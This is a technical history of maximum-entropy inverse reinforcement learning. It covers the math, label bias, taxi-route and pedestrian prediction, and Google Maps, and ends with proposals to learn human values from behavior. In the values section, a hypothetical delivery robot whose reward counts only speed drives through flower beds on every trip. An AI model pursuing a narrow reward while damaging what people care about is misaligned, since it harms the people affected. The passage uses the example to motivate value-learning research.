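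The solution is to accept a small mismatch in each feature. Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire had shown in 2006 that this is equivalent to penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values, much as Ng and Russell's linear program penalized large rewards. In their experiments, Ziebart and colleagues used a fitting algorithm with a similar effect.

### Adding up paths without listing them

Both Z(w) and the gradient are sums over all paths. A driver with three choices at each of 40 intersections has about 12 billion billion paths, too many for an algorithm to list. Ziebart and colleagues instead used an algorithm that makes two passes through the states.

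The backward pass computes Z(s), the sum of exp(total reward) over all paths from state s to the destination. It starts with Z = 1 at the destination and works backward. When each action a leads to a single next state s′,

Z(s, a) = exp(r(s)) Z(s′)

Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a), summing over actions

The probability of an action is then its share of the total:

P(a | s) = Z(s, a) / Z(s)

The forward pass uses these probabilities to compute D(s, t), the probability of being in state s after t steps. It starts from the known starting state and repeatedly applies

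D(s′, t + 1) = Σ D(s, t) P(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summing over s and a

Summing D(s, t) over all t gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and adding the results over all states gives the expected feature totals under the model.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrated their model with three equally good routes from A to B. Suppose routes 1 and 2 share a first stretch with a cost of 1, then split into separate roads with a cost of 1 each. Route 3 is a single road with a cost of 2.

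| Place | Cost | Z from the backward pass | Expected visits from the forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 1/3 |
| Road 2 | 1 | 0.368 | 1/3 |
| Road 3 | 2 | 0.135 | 1/3 |
| Shared stretch | 1 | 0.271 | 2/3 |
| A | 0 | 0.406 | 1 |

The shared stretch accounts for two-thirds of the total at A because two routes use it. The driver therefore enters it with probability 2/3 and then takes road 1 or road 2 with equal probability, so each route has probability 1/3.

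If the expert can travel in loops, there are infinitely many paths, and Z can be infinite even when every road has a cost. Suppose a driver at an intersection can either go home or circle one of two blocks and return to the same intersection. There are 2ⁿ paths with n loops. If each loop costs 0.5, each additional loop doubles the number of paths but multiplies each path's contribution to Z by about 0.61, so Z grows without limit. Z is finite if each loop costs more than about 0.69. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that the best-fitting weights always give a finite Z if the recorded drivers all reached their destinations.

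### Label bias

The noisily rational models of 2007, which assign probabilities one action at a time, give a different answer for the three routes. At A, the best path through the shared stretch costs 2, and so does route 3, so each direction has a probability of 1/2. The probability of entering the shared stretch is then divided between two roads:

| Route | Maximum entropy | One action at a time |
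|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |

The second model has label bias, a problem already known from models that label sequences, such as the words in a sentence. It divides probability among the options at each junction separately, so a path through many junctions gets a lower probability than an equally good path through few. A route's probability can also depend on the direction of travel. If the three routes meet only at B, a driver going back to A faces one three-way choice, and the model gives each route a probability of 1/3.

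Label bias can even make a worse route the most likely. If routes 1 and 2 cost 1.8 and route 3 still costs 2, the action-by-action model gives route 3 a probability of 45 percent and the other two 27.5 percent each. The maximum-entropy model gives route 3 29 percent and the others 35 percent each.

The bias also affects the inferred rewards. If drivers use all three routes equally often, two-thirds of them enter the stretch shared by routes 1 and 2. An observer using the action-by-action model concludes that routes 1 and 2 each have a reward 0.69 higher than route 3, while an observer using the maximum-entropy model concludes that all three are equally good.

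However, counting every path equally also has a weakness. Suppose routes 1 and 2 are identical except that they pass a small park on different sides. Most drivers would consider them the same route, and might then take route 3 about half the time. The maximum-entropy model still gives routes 1 and 2 two-thirds of the traffic, and would give them more if there were a third path around the park. Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on their taxi data to see which described drivers better.

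### Gambles with impossible luck

So far, each action has led to a known next state. When outcomes are random, a path depends on luck as well as on the expert's choices. The 2008 model handled this by multiplying each path's exponential reward by the probability of its transitions:

P(ξ) ≈ exp(w · f(ξ)) × Π P(s′ | s, a) / Z

Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or an even gamble between +2 and −2. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so an agent that cares only about the average should be indifferent. The formula gives:

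| Path | Transition probability | exp(reward) | Product | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21% |
| Gamble and win | 0.5 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 78% |
| Gamble and lose | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1% |

The agent gambles 79 percent of the time and wins 98 percent of those gambles, although the odds are even. If the loss is 100 instead of 2, the agent still gambles about 79 percent of the time, because the losing path already had almost no influence.

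Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the error by moving the transition probability into the exponent, where it becomes an extra penalty. In effect, the agent can choose to win by accepting a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, whereas a real agent can't choose how a coin lands. A win worth 2 then has a net value of 1.31, compared with 0 for the safe option.

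Ziebart and colleagues knew that the formula was an approximation. Their original expression averaged over every possible set of outcomes, where each set fixed in advance how every action would turn out. That expression is usually impractical to compute, so they assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behavior. The original expression is also flawed because it models an agent that knows the outcomes beforehand. Such an agent gambles 88 percent of the time when it would win and 12 percent of the time when it would lose. These average to the correct 50 percent only because the gamble is symmetrical. If the loss were 10, the gamble would be worth −4 on average, but the expression would still give a 44 percent probability of gambling.

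Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the original derivation for random outcomes as heuristic. They derive the same formula exactly from a different problem, which is to match the expert's features while staying as close as possible to the path probabilities that the dynamics alone would give. This gives the formula a rigorous basis but doesn't fix the gamble, because the new problem doesn't require that an agent be able to produce the resulting distribution by choosing actions.

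They also found that the published algorithm doesn't compute the formula's averages exactly, and report that the original authors confirmed this. In the gamble, for example, the forward pass uses the true odds, so it gives an average payoff of 0, but the average payoff in the table is 1.52. Snoswell and colleagues developed an exact algorithm that recovered rewards better in their experiments. None of these problems arises in road networks, where a turn reliably leads to the intended street.

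### Maximum causal entropy

The 2009 paper presented a new recursive formula for random outcomes. The printed version lacks a logarithm. With the logarithm restored, it is the formula that Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey published with a full theory in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). In that theory, the probability of each action depends only on what the agent knows when it acts, so future states can't influence earlier choices.

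The quantity to maximize is the causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty about each action given the states and actions so far:

H(A‖S) = Σ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), summing over time steps t

Causal entropy leaves out the uncertainty about how the actions turn out. Gleave and Toyer show that an agent that maximizes the entropy of whole paths is attracted to random outcomes for their own sake, because path entropy is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the random transitions. If every reward in the gambling example were zero, this agent would gamble two-thirds of the time, because that makes all three paths equally likely, while an agent that maximizes causal entropy would gamble half the time.

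The learner again has to match the expert's feature totals, and the multipliers for this constraint again serve as reward weights. For given weights, the best policy maximizes the expected total of

r(s) − log π(a | s)

The second term is a bonus for unpredictability. At the last step, if Q(s, a) is the value of each action before the bonus, the learner chooses the probabilities that maximize

Σ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − log π(a | s)], summing over actions

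The solution is to make π(a | s) proportional to exp Q(s, a), and the highest achievable total is log Σ exp Q(s, a). This total is the value of the state for the step before, so the same calculation can continue backward to the start. With a discount factor, as in Gleave and Toyer's version, the result is a set of soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

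V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions a

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

This is the ordinary optimal Bellman equation with log Σ exp in place of the maximum. This function is a "soft" maximum, close to the highest value when one action is much better than the rest. For action values of 5 and 0, it gives 5.007. When both actions have a value of 5, it gives 5.69, because the second equally good action adds log 2.

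In the gambling example, winning has a value of 2 and losing a value of −2. The first equation averages these values before applying any exponential, so the gamble's Q is 0, the same as the safe option's, and the agent gambles half the time. If losing had a value of −10, the gamble's Q would be −4, and the agent would gamble only 1.8 percent of the time.

In the two-state world, with rewards of 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the soft values are 12.4 for L and 13.4 for R. They are higher than the ordinary values of 9 and 10 because they include the bonus for unpredictability. The agent leaves L with probability 0.71 at each step.

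When actions have predictable effects and there is no discounting, the new model is the same as the 2008 model. The probability of a path is the product of its action probabilities, and V(s′) in each factor cancels the −V(s′) in the next. Only the path's total reward and the value of the starting state remain:

P(ξ) = exp(total reward − V(s₀))

The three routes from A to B therefore still have equal probabilities, so the new model avoids label bias in the same way.

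### Luck in the demonstrations

Fitting the weights works as before. The algorithm solves the soft Bellman equations, runs a forward pass with the true transition probabilities, and adjusts the weights by the difference between observed and expected features. The problem is still convex, but the observed feature averages can now reflect chance transitions as well as the expert's choices.

Suppose an expert takes the even gamble twice and wins both times. The average recorded payoff is 2, but every policy has an expected payoff of 0, so no weights can match the recorded average. The algorithm would keep raising the weight on money without getting any closer. Ziebart and colleagues' conditions exclude this case because, under them, the expert's averages are calculated from the expert's choices and the known odds, so two gambles count as an average payoff of 0 whatever the outcomes were.

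With this correction, if a person picks a safe 0 half the time and a fair gamble the other half, any weight on money fits the causal model, so the choices don't reveal how much the person cares about money. Under the exact version of the 2008 formula, only a weight of zero fits, so an observer would wrongly conclude that the person doesn't care about money at all.

### A guarantee for the worst case

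Maximum entropy also has a justification that doesn't depend on Jaynes's principle. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to every path and receives a penalty of −log P(ξ), where ξ is the path the expert takes. The penalty is small if the forecaster considered that path likely and infinite if the forecaster gave it probability zero.

In the toll example, a forecaster who uses distribution B incurs an infinite penalty the first time the commuter takes the two-toll route. With distribution C, a route's penalty depends only on its number of tolls, so the average penalty is 1.30 bits for every pattern of trips that averages 0.5 tolls, including A and B. No other forecast has a lower worst-case average penalty.

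Ziebart and colleagues proved the corresponding result for causal entropy when the forecaster predicts each action from what has happened so far. They also noted that models that maximize ordinary entropy and then average over future states don't have this guarantee. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, writes that no other method with the same information about features can improve on the guarantee. A forecaster with better features, or with correct knowledge of how the expert makes decisions, can still predict more accurately.

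### Tests with simulated agents

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal model in three simulations. The most direct comparison with the older approach was a pursuit game on a 4 by 4 grid. Each of the three players had a success rate for its moves of between 20 and 100 percent, and liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others. To be left alone, a player being chased sometimes helped its pursuer corner a more attractive target.

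After training on five runs of 40 steps, the models predicted the players' actions. Across six versions of the game, the causal model consistently predicted better than a model that treated random outcomes as the 2008 method did. This is good evidence that the flaw matters when moves often fail, although the players were programs that followed nearly optimal policies.

The second test was to make a simulated helicopter hover. Ziebart and colleagues generated five imperfect demonstrations by adding noise to a good controller's actions, and compared the causal model with maximum margin planning. The controller from maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The controller that was optimal for the causal model's costs did better than the demonstrations. This is possible because the model treats part of the poor flying as random variation,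 and a controller that always takes the best action leaves that variation out.

The third test involved a simulated mechanic who couldn't see which parts of a car were broken and had to choose between tests and repairs. The causal model predicted the mechanic's next action better than simple frequency counts did, even with a tenth as much data.

### The same formulas in economics

The soft Bellman equations have the same form as those in Rust's 1987 model of engine replacement, including the smoothed maximum over actions. Bagnell, who helped develop the causal method, notes that the method can also be understood as optimal control with shocks the learner can't see, and cites Rust for this interpretation.

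The two derivations start from different assumptions. Rust assumed that Harold Zurcher always made the best decision, based partly on information that the records lack. The entropy derivation describes what a forecaster should expect and doesn't explain why the expert's choices vary. Gleave and Toyer offer a third account, in which the bonus for unpredictability lets the model treat poor actions as random mistakes.

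These accounts predict the same choices but can imply different actions for a machine. If a mechanic sometimes replaces an engine early by mistake, a machine should instead choose the action with the highest value. If the mechanic replaces it early because it sounds wrong, a machine that ignores the sound will do worse than the mechanic. If the records don't include the sound, the recorded decisions can't show which account is right.

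### The ambiguity that remains

Maximum entropy selects a single distribution over behavior from all those that match the expert's feature totals. This resolves an ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's method, which gave no rule for choosing among mixtures of policies. It also rules out the all-zero reward as an explanation for purposeful behavior, since under this model zero weights predict that the expert acts at random.

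Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning does not determine the expert's reward function. Gleave and Toyer prove that potential-based shaping changes the reward but leaves the soft policy unchanged, because it lowers Q(s, a) and V(s) by the same amount.

Snoswell and colleagues write that their version of the method gives unique reward parameters and so resolves the reward ambiguity. The weights on a particular list of features can be unique, because a short list usually can't express the shaped versions of a reward. But then the choice of features has excluded the shaped versions, and the expert's behavior provides no evidence against them.

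Even the weights aren't always unique. In the two-state world, adding the same constant to both weights still doesn't change the probabilities of runs of a fixed length, so the pair the algorithm returns depends on where it starts and how it penalizes large weights. The model determines the scale of the weights only because it assumes a fixed level of noise.

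## 2008 to 2009: Predicting taxi routes and pedestrian movement

The maximum-entropy method grew out of the practical problem of learning how people choose routes. In a 2007 workshop abstract, Ziebart and colleagues aimed to recommend routes that used some of cab drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. The same model can also forecast where a driver will go, and researchers later used it to forecast where a person will walk.

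### The taxi data

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The devices logged a position every 6 to 10 seconds. At 30 miles per hour, a cab travels 80 to 130 meters between readings, far enough to pass an intersection. To work out which roads the cabs had taken, they used a particle filter, which simulates many vehicles on the road network and concentrates on those that best fit the readings.

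They then divided the traces into about 13,000 trips, starting a new trip wherever a cab had stopped for long enough. This is difficult with taxis because letting out a passenger can take no longer than waiting at a red light. A missed stop joins two trips into one, which can look like a strange detour to the second destination. The group discarded about 30 percent of the trips because they had fewer than 10 road segments, were too noisy or went in circles, as a cab might when looking for a fare. The results therefore apply only to fairly direct trips.

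Each trip had its own destination, where costs stopped accumulating, so each trip was a separate MDP on the map of 300,000 road segments. Ziebart and colleagues assumed the cost of a road doesn't depend on where the driver is going, which let them learn one set of weights from all the trips. The 22 features were the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed category and on roads with each number of lanes, plus the number of times the driver went straight or turned left, right, hard left or hard right. The model also learned a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds per road segment, about the time it takes to drive 40 meters on an interstate at 65 miles per hour. This discouraged routes made up of many short roads.

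The group trained on 20 percent of the remaining trips and tested on the other 80 percent, or 7,403 trips. Researchers usually train on the larger share, but about 1,850 trips are plenty for estimating so few weights, and a large test set makes it easier to detect small differences between models.

### How much better were the predictions?

Each model received the start and end of a test trip and predicted the route between them. Ziebart and colleagues measured how much of the driver's route, by distance, each prediction matched, and how many predictions matched at least 90 percent. They also calculated the average log-probability of the drivers' routes for the two models that assign probabilities.

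| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action by action, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The action-by-action model is the noisily rational model that the Bayesian and gradient methods of 2007 used. The maximum-entropy model reduced the unmatched distance by 23 percent compared with the fastest route, 14 percent compared with maximum margin planning, and only 5 percent compared with the best action-by-action prediction. It matched about 730 more trips than the fastest route did and 165 more than its closest competitor.

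The improvements were statistically significant at the 1 percent level. However, trips by the same 25 drivers aren't fully independent, and the test didn't separate new drivers from those in the training set, so the result gives little evidence of how well the model would work for other drivers.

The fastest-route model was also a weak baseline. It estimated travel times from each road's speed category and included no delays for turns or traffic, while the learned models could assign a weight to every kind of turn. Part of their advantage may therefore come from better estimates of travel time rather than from learning what drivers prefer.

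The maximum-entropy model's gain over the action-by-action model is clearer in the probabilities. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 1.06 means that it typically gave the driver's route about 2.9 times as much probability. These probabilities matter for estimating how likely a driver is to use a particular street, which can't be done from a single predicted route.

### Forecasting the destination

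Often a driver doesn't enter a destination, so the forecaster has to infer it from the first part of the trip. Bayes' rule makes this possible. Let Z(A, d) be the sum of exp(total reward) over all paths from A to destination d, which the backward pass already calculates. After the driver has gone from A to B, the probability of each destination is proportional to

P(d) × Z(B, d) / Z(A, d)

P(d) is the prior probability of the destination, estimated from earlier trips. The cost of driving from A to B is the same for every destination, so it cancels out. The ratio is large if the trip so far has brought the driver much closer to d.

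Suppose a driver can reach either the airport or the stadium at a cost of 10. A few blocks later, the cost is 9 to the airport and 11 to the stadium. If we count only the lowest-cost path to each destination, the ratio is e¹ for the airport and e⁻¹ for the stadium, so these few blocks multiply the odds in favor of the airport by e², or about 7.4. If the stadium was three times as likely as the airport at the start, the airport now has a probability of 71 percent.

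Ziebart and colleagues first tested this on trips that ended in one of five places around Pittsburgh. In one example, a driver heading west was very unlikely to be going to any of the three eastern destinations. The route didn't distinguish well between the other two, so their probabilities depended mainly on the prior.

### Navigate Like a Cabbie

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) gave the model much more information about each trip. They had surveyed 21 students about their preferred routes between familiar places in six situations, such as rush hour or just after snow. For the trip the students knew best, none of the seven routes was the favorite of more than eight students in any situation, and 15 students changed routes depending on the situation. Google Maps and Microsoft's MapPoint both recommended a route that at most two students preferred.

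The new features therefore included the time of day, whether it was a weekend, and reports of accidents, congestion and closures. The group also gave every road segment its own feature, which can account for anything the other features miss, such as glare from the evening sun. But the weight for a street in Pittsburgh does not help predict routes in another city. This time, the group used 80 percent of the trips for training and penalized large weights to prevent overfitting.

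They compared the model with Markov models, a form of behavioral cloning that counts what drivers did before at the same intersection. Some of these models took the destination into account, which surprisingly made their predictions of the next turn worse. Accuracy fell from 85.8 percent when the whole map counted as one destination to 59.3 percent with 4 million destinations. With so many destinations, the training data rarely included another driver at the same intersection heading for the same place. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it learns one set of costs from trips to every destination.

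The best Markov model correctly predicted 86.2 percent of 55,725 choices at intersections. The maximum-entropy model correctly predicted 91.0 percent without information about time and traffic. With that information, it correctly predicted 93.2 percent, making about half as many mistakes as the Markov model.

The later study's model matched 82.6 percent of the distance on whole routes, compared with 72.5 percent for the fastest route and 62.5 percent for the best Markov model. It matched at least 90 percent of the route on 61.0 percent of trips, up from 52.98 percent in the first study. The fastest-route score had barely changed, so the test trips were probably about as hard as before. The improvement could have come from the extra training data, the extra features or both. The group didn't test maximum margin planning or the action-by-action model again, so it isn't clear whether they would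 have improved as much.

For destinations, the main competitor was Predestination, a system that John Krumm and Eric Horvitz had introduced in 2006. It divides the map into cells and assumes that drivers take efficient routes through them. The table gives the distance in kilometers between the predicted and true destinations on 1,881 test trips, using the best version of each method at each point:

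| Share of trip observed | Markov model | Predestination | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.31 | 7.74 | 6.70 |
| 20% | 8.50 | 7.26 | 5.81 |
| 40% | 7.91 | 5.17 | 5.01 |
| 60% | 7.58 | 4.46 | 4.70 |
| 80% | 6.94 | 3.95 | 3.98 |
| 90% | 6.40 | 3.69 | 3.13 |

The maximum-entropy model had its largest advantage early in the trip, when a forecast is most useful. It was slightly less accurate than Predestination after 60 and 80 percent of the trip, but more accurate again after 90 percent. The comparison slightly favors the maximum-entropy model because the group's version of Predestination used a simpler prior than the original. Errors of several kilometers are partly due to the use of taxi drivers, who go to far more places than most drivers do.

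The early predictions are less informative than they look. The error of 6.70 kilometers comes from averaging the locations of all possible destinations, weighted by their probabilities. If the two most likely destinations are on opposite sides of a river, the average may be in the river. The single most probable destination after 10 percent of the trip had an error of 11.18 kilometers, the worst of all the methods. But a system that warns drivers about an accident doesn't need a single destination, because it can add up the probabilities of all the routes that pass the accident.

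### Predicting where people will walk

*Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) used the maximum-entropy model to help robots stay out of people's way. The work drew on weeks of indoor movement data, according to Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010).

A model of pedestrian movement can divide the floor of a room into small cells, in place of a road network, and treat a step to a neighboring cell as an action. Each cell has a penalty that depends on features of its surroundings, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Training adjusts the penalties as it did for taxi routes. If people keep farther from the walls than the model predicts, the penalty for walking near a wall goes up until the predicted and observed distances match.

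People don't announce their goals when they walk into a room. Rehder and Kloeden (2015), in *Goal-Directed Pedestrian Prediction*, describe the 2009 method as learning both a goal-directed policy and a prior over goals from the paths people took. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each goal as the person walks. To forecast the person's position, the model combines the forecasts for all the goals:

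P(in cell s at time t) = Σ P(g | path so far) × P(in cell s at time t | g), summing over goals g

The forward pass provides the last term. The robot needs a forecast for each moment because crossing someone's path five seconds after they have passed is harmless.

The robot's planner balances the time it takes to reach its own goal against the disruption to pedestrians. Suppose the direct route takes 10 seconds but would block anyone walking to the coffee machine, and a detour takes 14 seconds. The designer treats blocking someone as equivalent to an 8-second delay. If there is a 70 percent chance that a person who has just come in is heading for the coffee machine, the direct route has an expected total of 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 15.6 seconds, so the robot takes the detour. If the person turns toward the exit and the probability falls to 10 percent, the total drops to 10.8 seconds, and the robot takes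 the direct route.

Ziebart and colleagues reported a quantitative improvement, and according to a Carnegie Mellon University project page, their forecasts were more accurate than those of typical linear models. Such models assume that people keep moving in a straight line at their current speed. This works well for the next half second, but over several seconds it can predict that someone will walk through a table. Beating these models is therefore good evidence that planning helps with longer forecasts in a furnished room, but it is a fairly easy test of the method as a whole.

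The group also emphasized that the learned costs carry over to a rearranged room or another building. If someone moves a table, the model can predict new paths around it, whereas a model that counts past steps would still predict paths through the table's new position. The prior over goals is harder to transfer, because if someone moves the coffee machine, people will still avoid walls but will walk to a different place.

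### What a map of costs leaves out

A cost for each cell can't represent momentum, since a person who is walking quickly rarely turns around at once. The designer could add direction and speed to the state, but distinguishing eight directions and three speeds would make the planning problem 24 times as large. Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009), in *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning*, avoided this by combining planning with behavioral cloning:

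P(a | o) is proportional to exp(−E(o, a) − Q(o, a))

Here o is everything the forecaster observes. Q is the cost of taking action a and then following the lowest-cost path to the goal, calculated on the simple map. E is a learned score for the action. Computing E requires no planning, and it can depend on details such as momentum or an obstacle in the road. The group tested the method on taxi drivers' turns and on pedestrians in an office, and reported that it performed better than earlier approaches.

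Fitting this model isn't a convex problem. Ratliff and colleagues proved that, without E, the objective for a path of T steps with n choices each is at most T log n above a convex function. They called this "almost-convex", but the guarantee is weak because T log n is also the penalty for guessing every action at random. In their experiments, the starting point made little difference, which is better evidence that the lack of convexity does little harm.

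Pedestrians also react to one another. In *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments*, Henry, Vollmer and colleagues (2010) taught a simulated robot to move through crowds in a humanlike way, and extended the method to robots that can sense only part of their surroundings. The more recent *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a neural network to learn, from a few demonstrations, a map of rewards based on the room's layout and people's movements. It was tested in a simulation where one robot met one person in narrow spaces, a much simpler situation than a busy corridor.

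### From Pittsburgh to Google Maps

The scale of route prediction has since grown much further. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system with 200 million states and 360 million reward parameters, trained on 110 million trips. Google's researchers divided the world into regions, gave each its own reward function and trained these functions in parallel. Training the final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

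To reduce the computation, they considered all possible paths for a limited number of steps and assumed that travelers take the best path after that. With zero steps, the method is essentially maximum margin planning. With one step, it is the action-by-action model of 2007, and with no limit, it is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 percent faster than with the maximum-entropy method.

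The researchers compared the system with a baseline that minimized predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The system predicted the exact route for 49.6 percent of driving trips worldwide, compared with 42.8 percent for the baseline. They reported this as a 15.9 percent relative improvement. For mopeds and other two-wheelers in nine test cities, the share rose from 44.8 to 55.6 percent, a relative gain of 24.1 percent.

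Most of the gain over the simplest learned models came from richer reward functions rather than from the choice of algorithm. These were the results for driving in the nine cities:

| Method | Linear reward | Largest reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning (LEARCH) | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Action by action | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Ten-step method | 45.5% | 50.3% |

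Maximum margin planning did worst, as it had among the learned models in Pittsburgh. But the maximum-entropy model's advantage over the action-by-action model almost disappeared, which suggests that label bias has little effect on which single route ranks best in real road networks.

The largest reward model included a separate parameter for every road segment, much like the individual street features in the second taxi study. These parameters helped correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned to offset the mistaken penalty on it.

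Google used the system in Google Maps to learn rewards instead of a policy. The rewards don't depend on the destination, so Google can calculate them once for every road and store them. When someone asks for directions, a fast search finds the route with the highest total reward, whereas a learned policy would have to run again at every step of the route.

The researchers acknowledged that flawed demonstrations would teach the model some rewards that don't reflect what travelers want. The data adds to this problem because all the trips came from people navigating with Google Maps. Many of them presumably followed the suggested route, so the system learned partly from the app's own earlier recommendations.

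## After 2010: Inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn human values

Rust's engine costs and Ziebart's road costs each described what people wanted in one narrow task. In the mid-2010s, researchers concerned about advanced AI proposed using inverse reinforcement learning to teach machines what people value in general. The founding papers had proposed only narrower uses in science and engineering.

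### Who proposed it

The idea that machines could learn values from examples is older than inverse reinforcement learning. In 1982, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that would form general theories from discussions of ethics and many examples of behavior that people called ethical. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) quote this passage in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, but they consider learning from examples unsafe because a machine could pick up the wrong principle from a coincidence in them.

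The third edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2009), discussed machines that might improve themselves until they far exceeded human intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reproduced the passage in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*. Russell and Norvig described a proposal for designing machines from the start to want not to harm humans. They called the challenge one of mechanism design, meaning the design of rules and checks that keep a system friendly as it changes. This differs from inferring values from behavior. The 2009 edition had no section on inverse reinforcement learning, but the fourth edition added one in 2020.

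Dewey (2011) came closer in *Learning What to Value*. He argued that reinforcement learning agents would pursue their rewards at the expense of human goals, and proposed "value learners", which start without a known utility function. A value learner averages over the possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, much as Ramachandran and Amir did with reward functions.

But Dewey left the designer to define what counts as evidence about the utility function, and none of his eight references is about inverse reinforcement learning.

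By early 2014, Russell does not seem to have connected inverse reinforcement learning with learning human values. The charity evaluator GiveWell published notes from a conversation with him, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). According to these notes, he thought it was unclear how to encode a utility function without risking unacceptable decisions, and that child-rearing was the only available model for preparing a machine to act sensibly among people. The notes don't mention inverse reinforcement learning, though they are only a summary. That November, in *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" but named no method for achieving it.

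In the spring of 2015, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell described inverse reinforcement learning as one way a machine could get an approximation of human values. In his example, a domestic robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine and then seem happy. The robot should learn from this that people value coffee in the morning.

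Others were working on the same problem. In January 2015, Nate Soares of MIRI published a report, summarized in MIRI's *New report* (2015), on how a system might learn what to value from labeled examples. The report discussed inverse reinforcement learning only briefly. Russell is therefore the most likely person to have first proposed using inverse reinforcement learning to learn human values, about 16 years after he named it. This fits his recollection of making the connection in 2014, but similar ideas were circulating in online discussions, so it isn't certain that he was first.

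### The argument

The most ambitious version of the proposal is to learn an explicit utility function from human behavior and have an AI system maximize it. *What is ambitious value learning?* gives this plan its name. The argument for it has four steps:

1. People can't write down their values completely.
2. Their behavior is evidence of their values.
3. A reward function inferred from that behavior would also apply in new situations.
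4. A machine should therefore infer the reward function and pursue it.

There is good evidence that people can't write down their values. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photos before asking the men to explain their choice. Very few noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. People who can't reliably explain a choice they made moments ago are unlikely to produce a complete list of what matters to them.

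Omissions from a reward function can also do harm. Russell observed in 2014 that a system that optimizes some variables will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a delivery robot's reward depends only on speed. If driving through flower beds saves two seconds, the robot will do so on every trip, because its reward ignores damage to the flowers. A more capable robot would find more shortcuts of this kind.

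### Behavior as evidence

Much of what people value, such as keeping a vase unbroken, doesn't show up as an action. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues pointed out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that a robot arriving in a home can still find evidence of such preferences in how the home looks, because the people living there have already arranged it to suit themselves.

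Their method extends maximum causal entropy to a single observation. The robot sees only the current state s₀ and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to it:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(history | w), summing over histories that end in s₀

It then searches for the reward weights w that make s₀ most probable. Suppose a resident who didn't care about a vase would have had a 50 percent chance of breaking it by now, and one who did care would have had a 1 percent chance. One intact vase roughly doubles the odds that the resident cares, and ten intact vases multiply the odds by about 900 if the risks were independent.

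In one of their simulations, the robot had no instructions, but it saw two apples in a basket near some trees and correctly inferred that it should harvest apples. In another, it learned that using up batteries to keep a toy train running was acceptable, which methods that penalized every side effect failed to learn. But when a vase stood far from any route the resident would have taken, the robot broke it, because an intact vase there was no evidence that the resident had taken care to avoid it. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot hand-coded features and exact knowledge of how its small simulated world worked, and acknowledged that these assumptions were unrealistic.

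Books, films and news reports provide evidence on a larger scale. Russell suggested in 2015 that machines could learn from who wins medals and who goes to jail. This evidence includes people's reactions to behavior, which matter because not all behavior deserves copying. According to an essay in Scientific American, some people are "just plain evil", and the others have different values that can conflict.

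Inferences from observed situations to new ones are weaker. A reward function that fits behavior in one environment can fail in another, even for a simple task, and many important questions about human values have never come up in anyone's behavior. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the value generalization problem and proposes inferring values from other values as well as from actions. For example, someone who opposes cruelty to dogs because dogs can suffer probably also opposes cruelty to an unfamiliar animal that can suffer. An ordinary reward function with a separate weight for each kind of animal would miss that connection. The proposal depends on people's values having this rational structure, and someone who opposes cruelty to dogs simply because they like dogs would be an exception.

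### A robot that shouldn't want coffee

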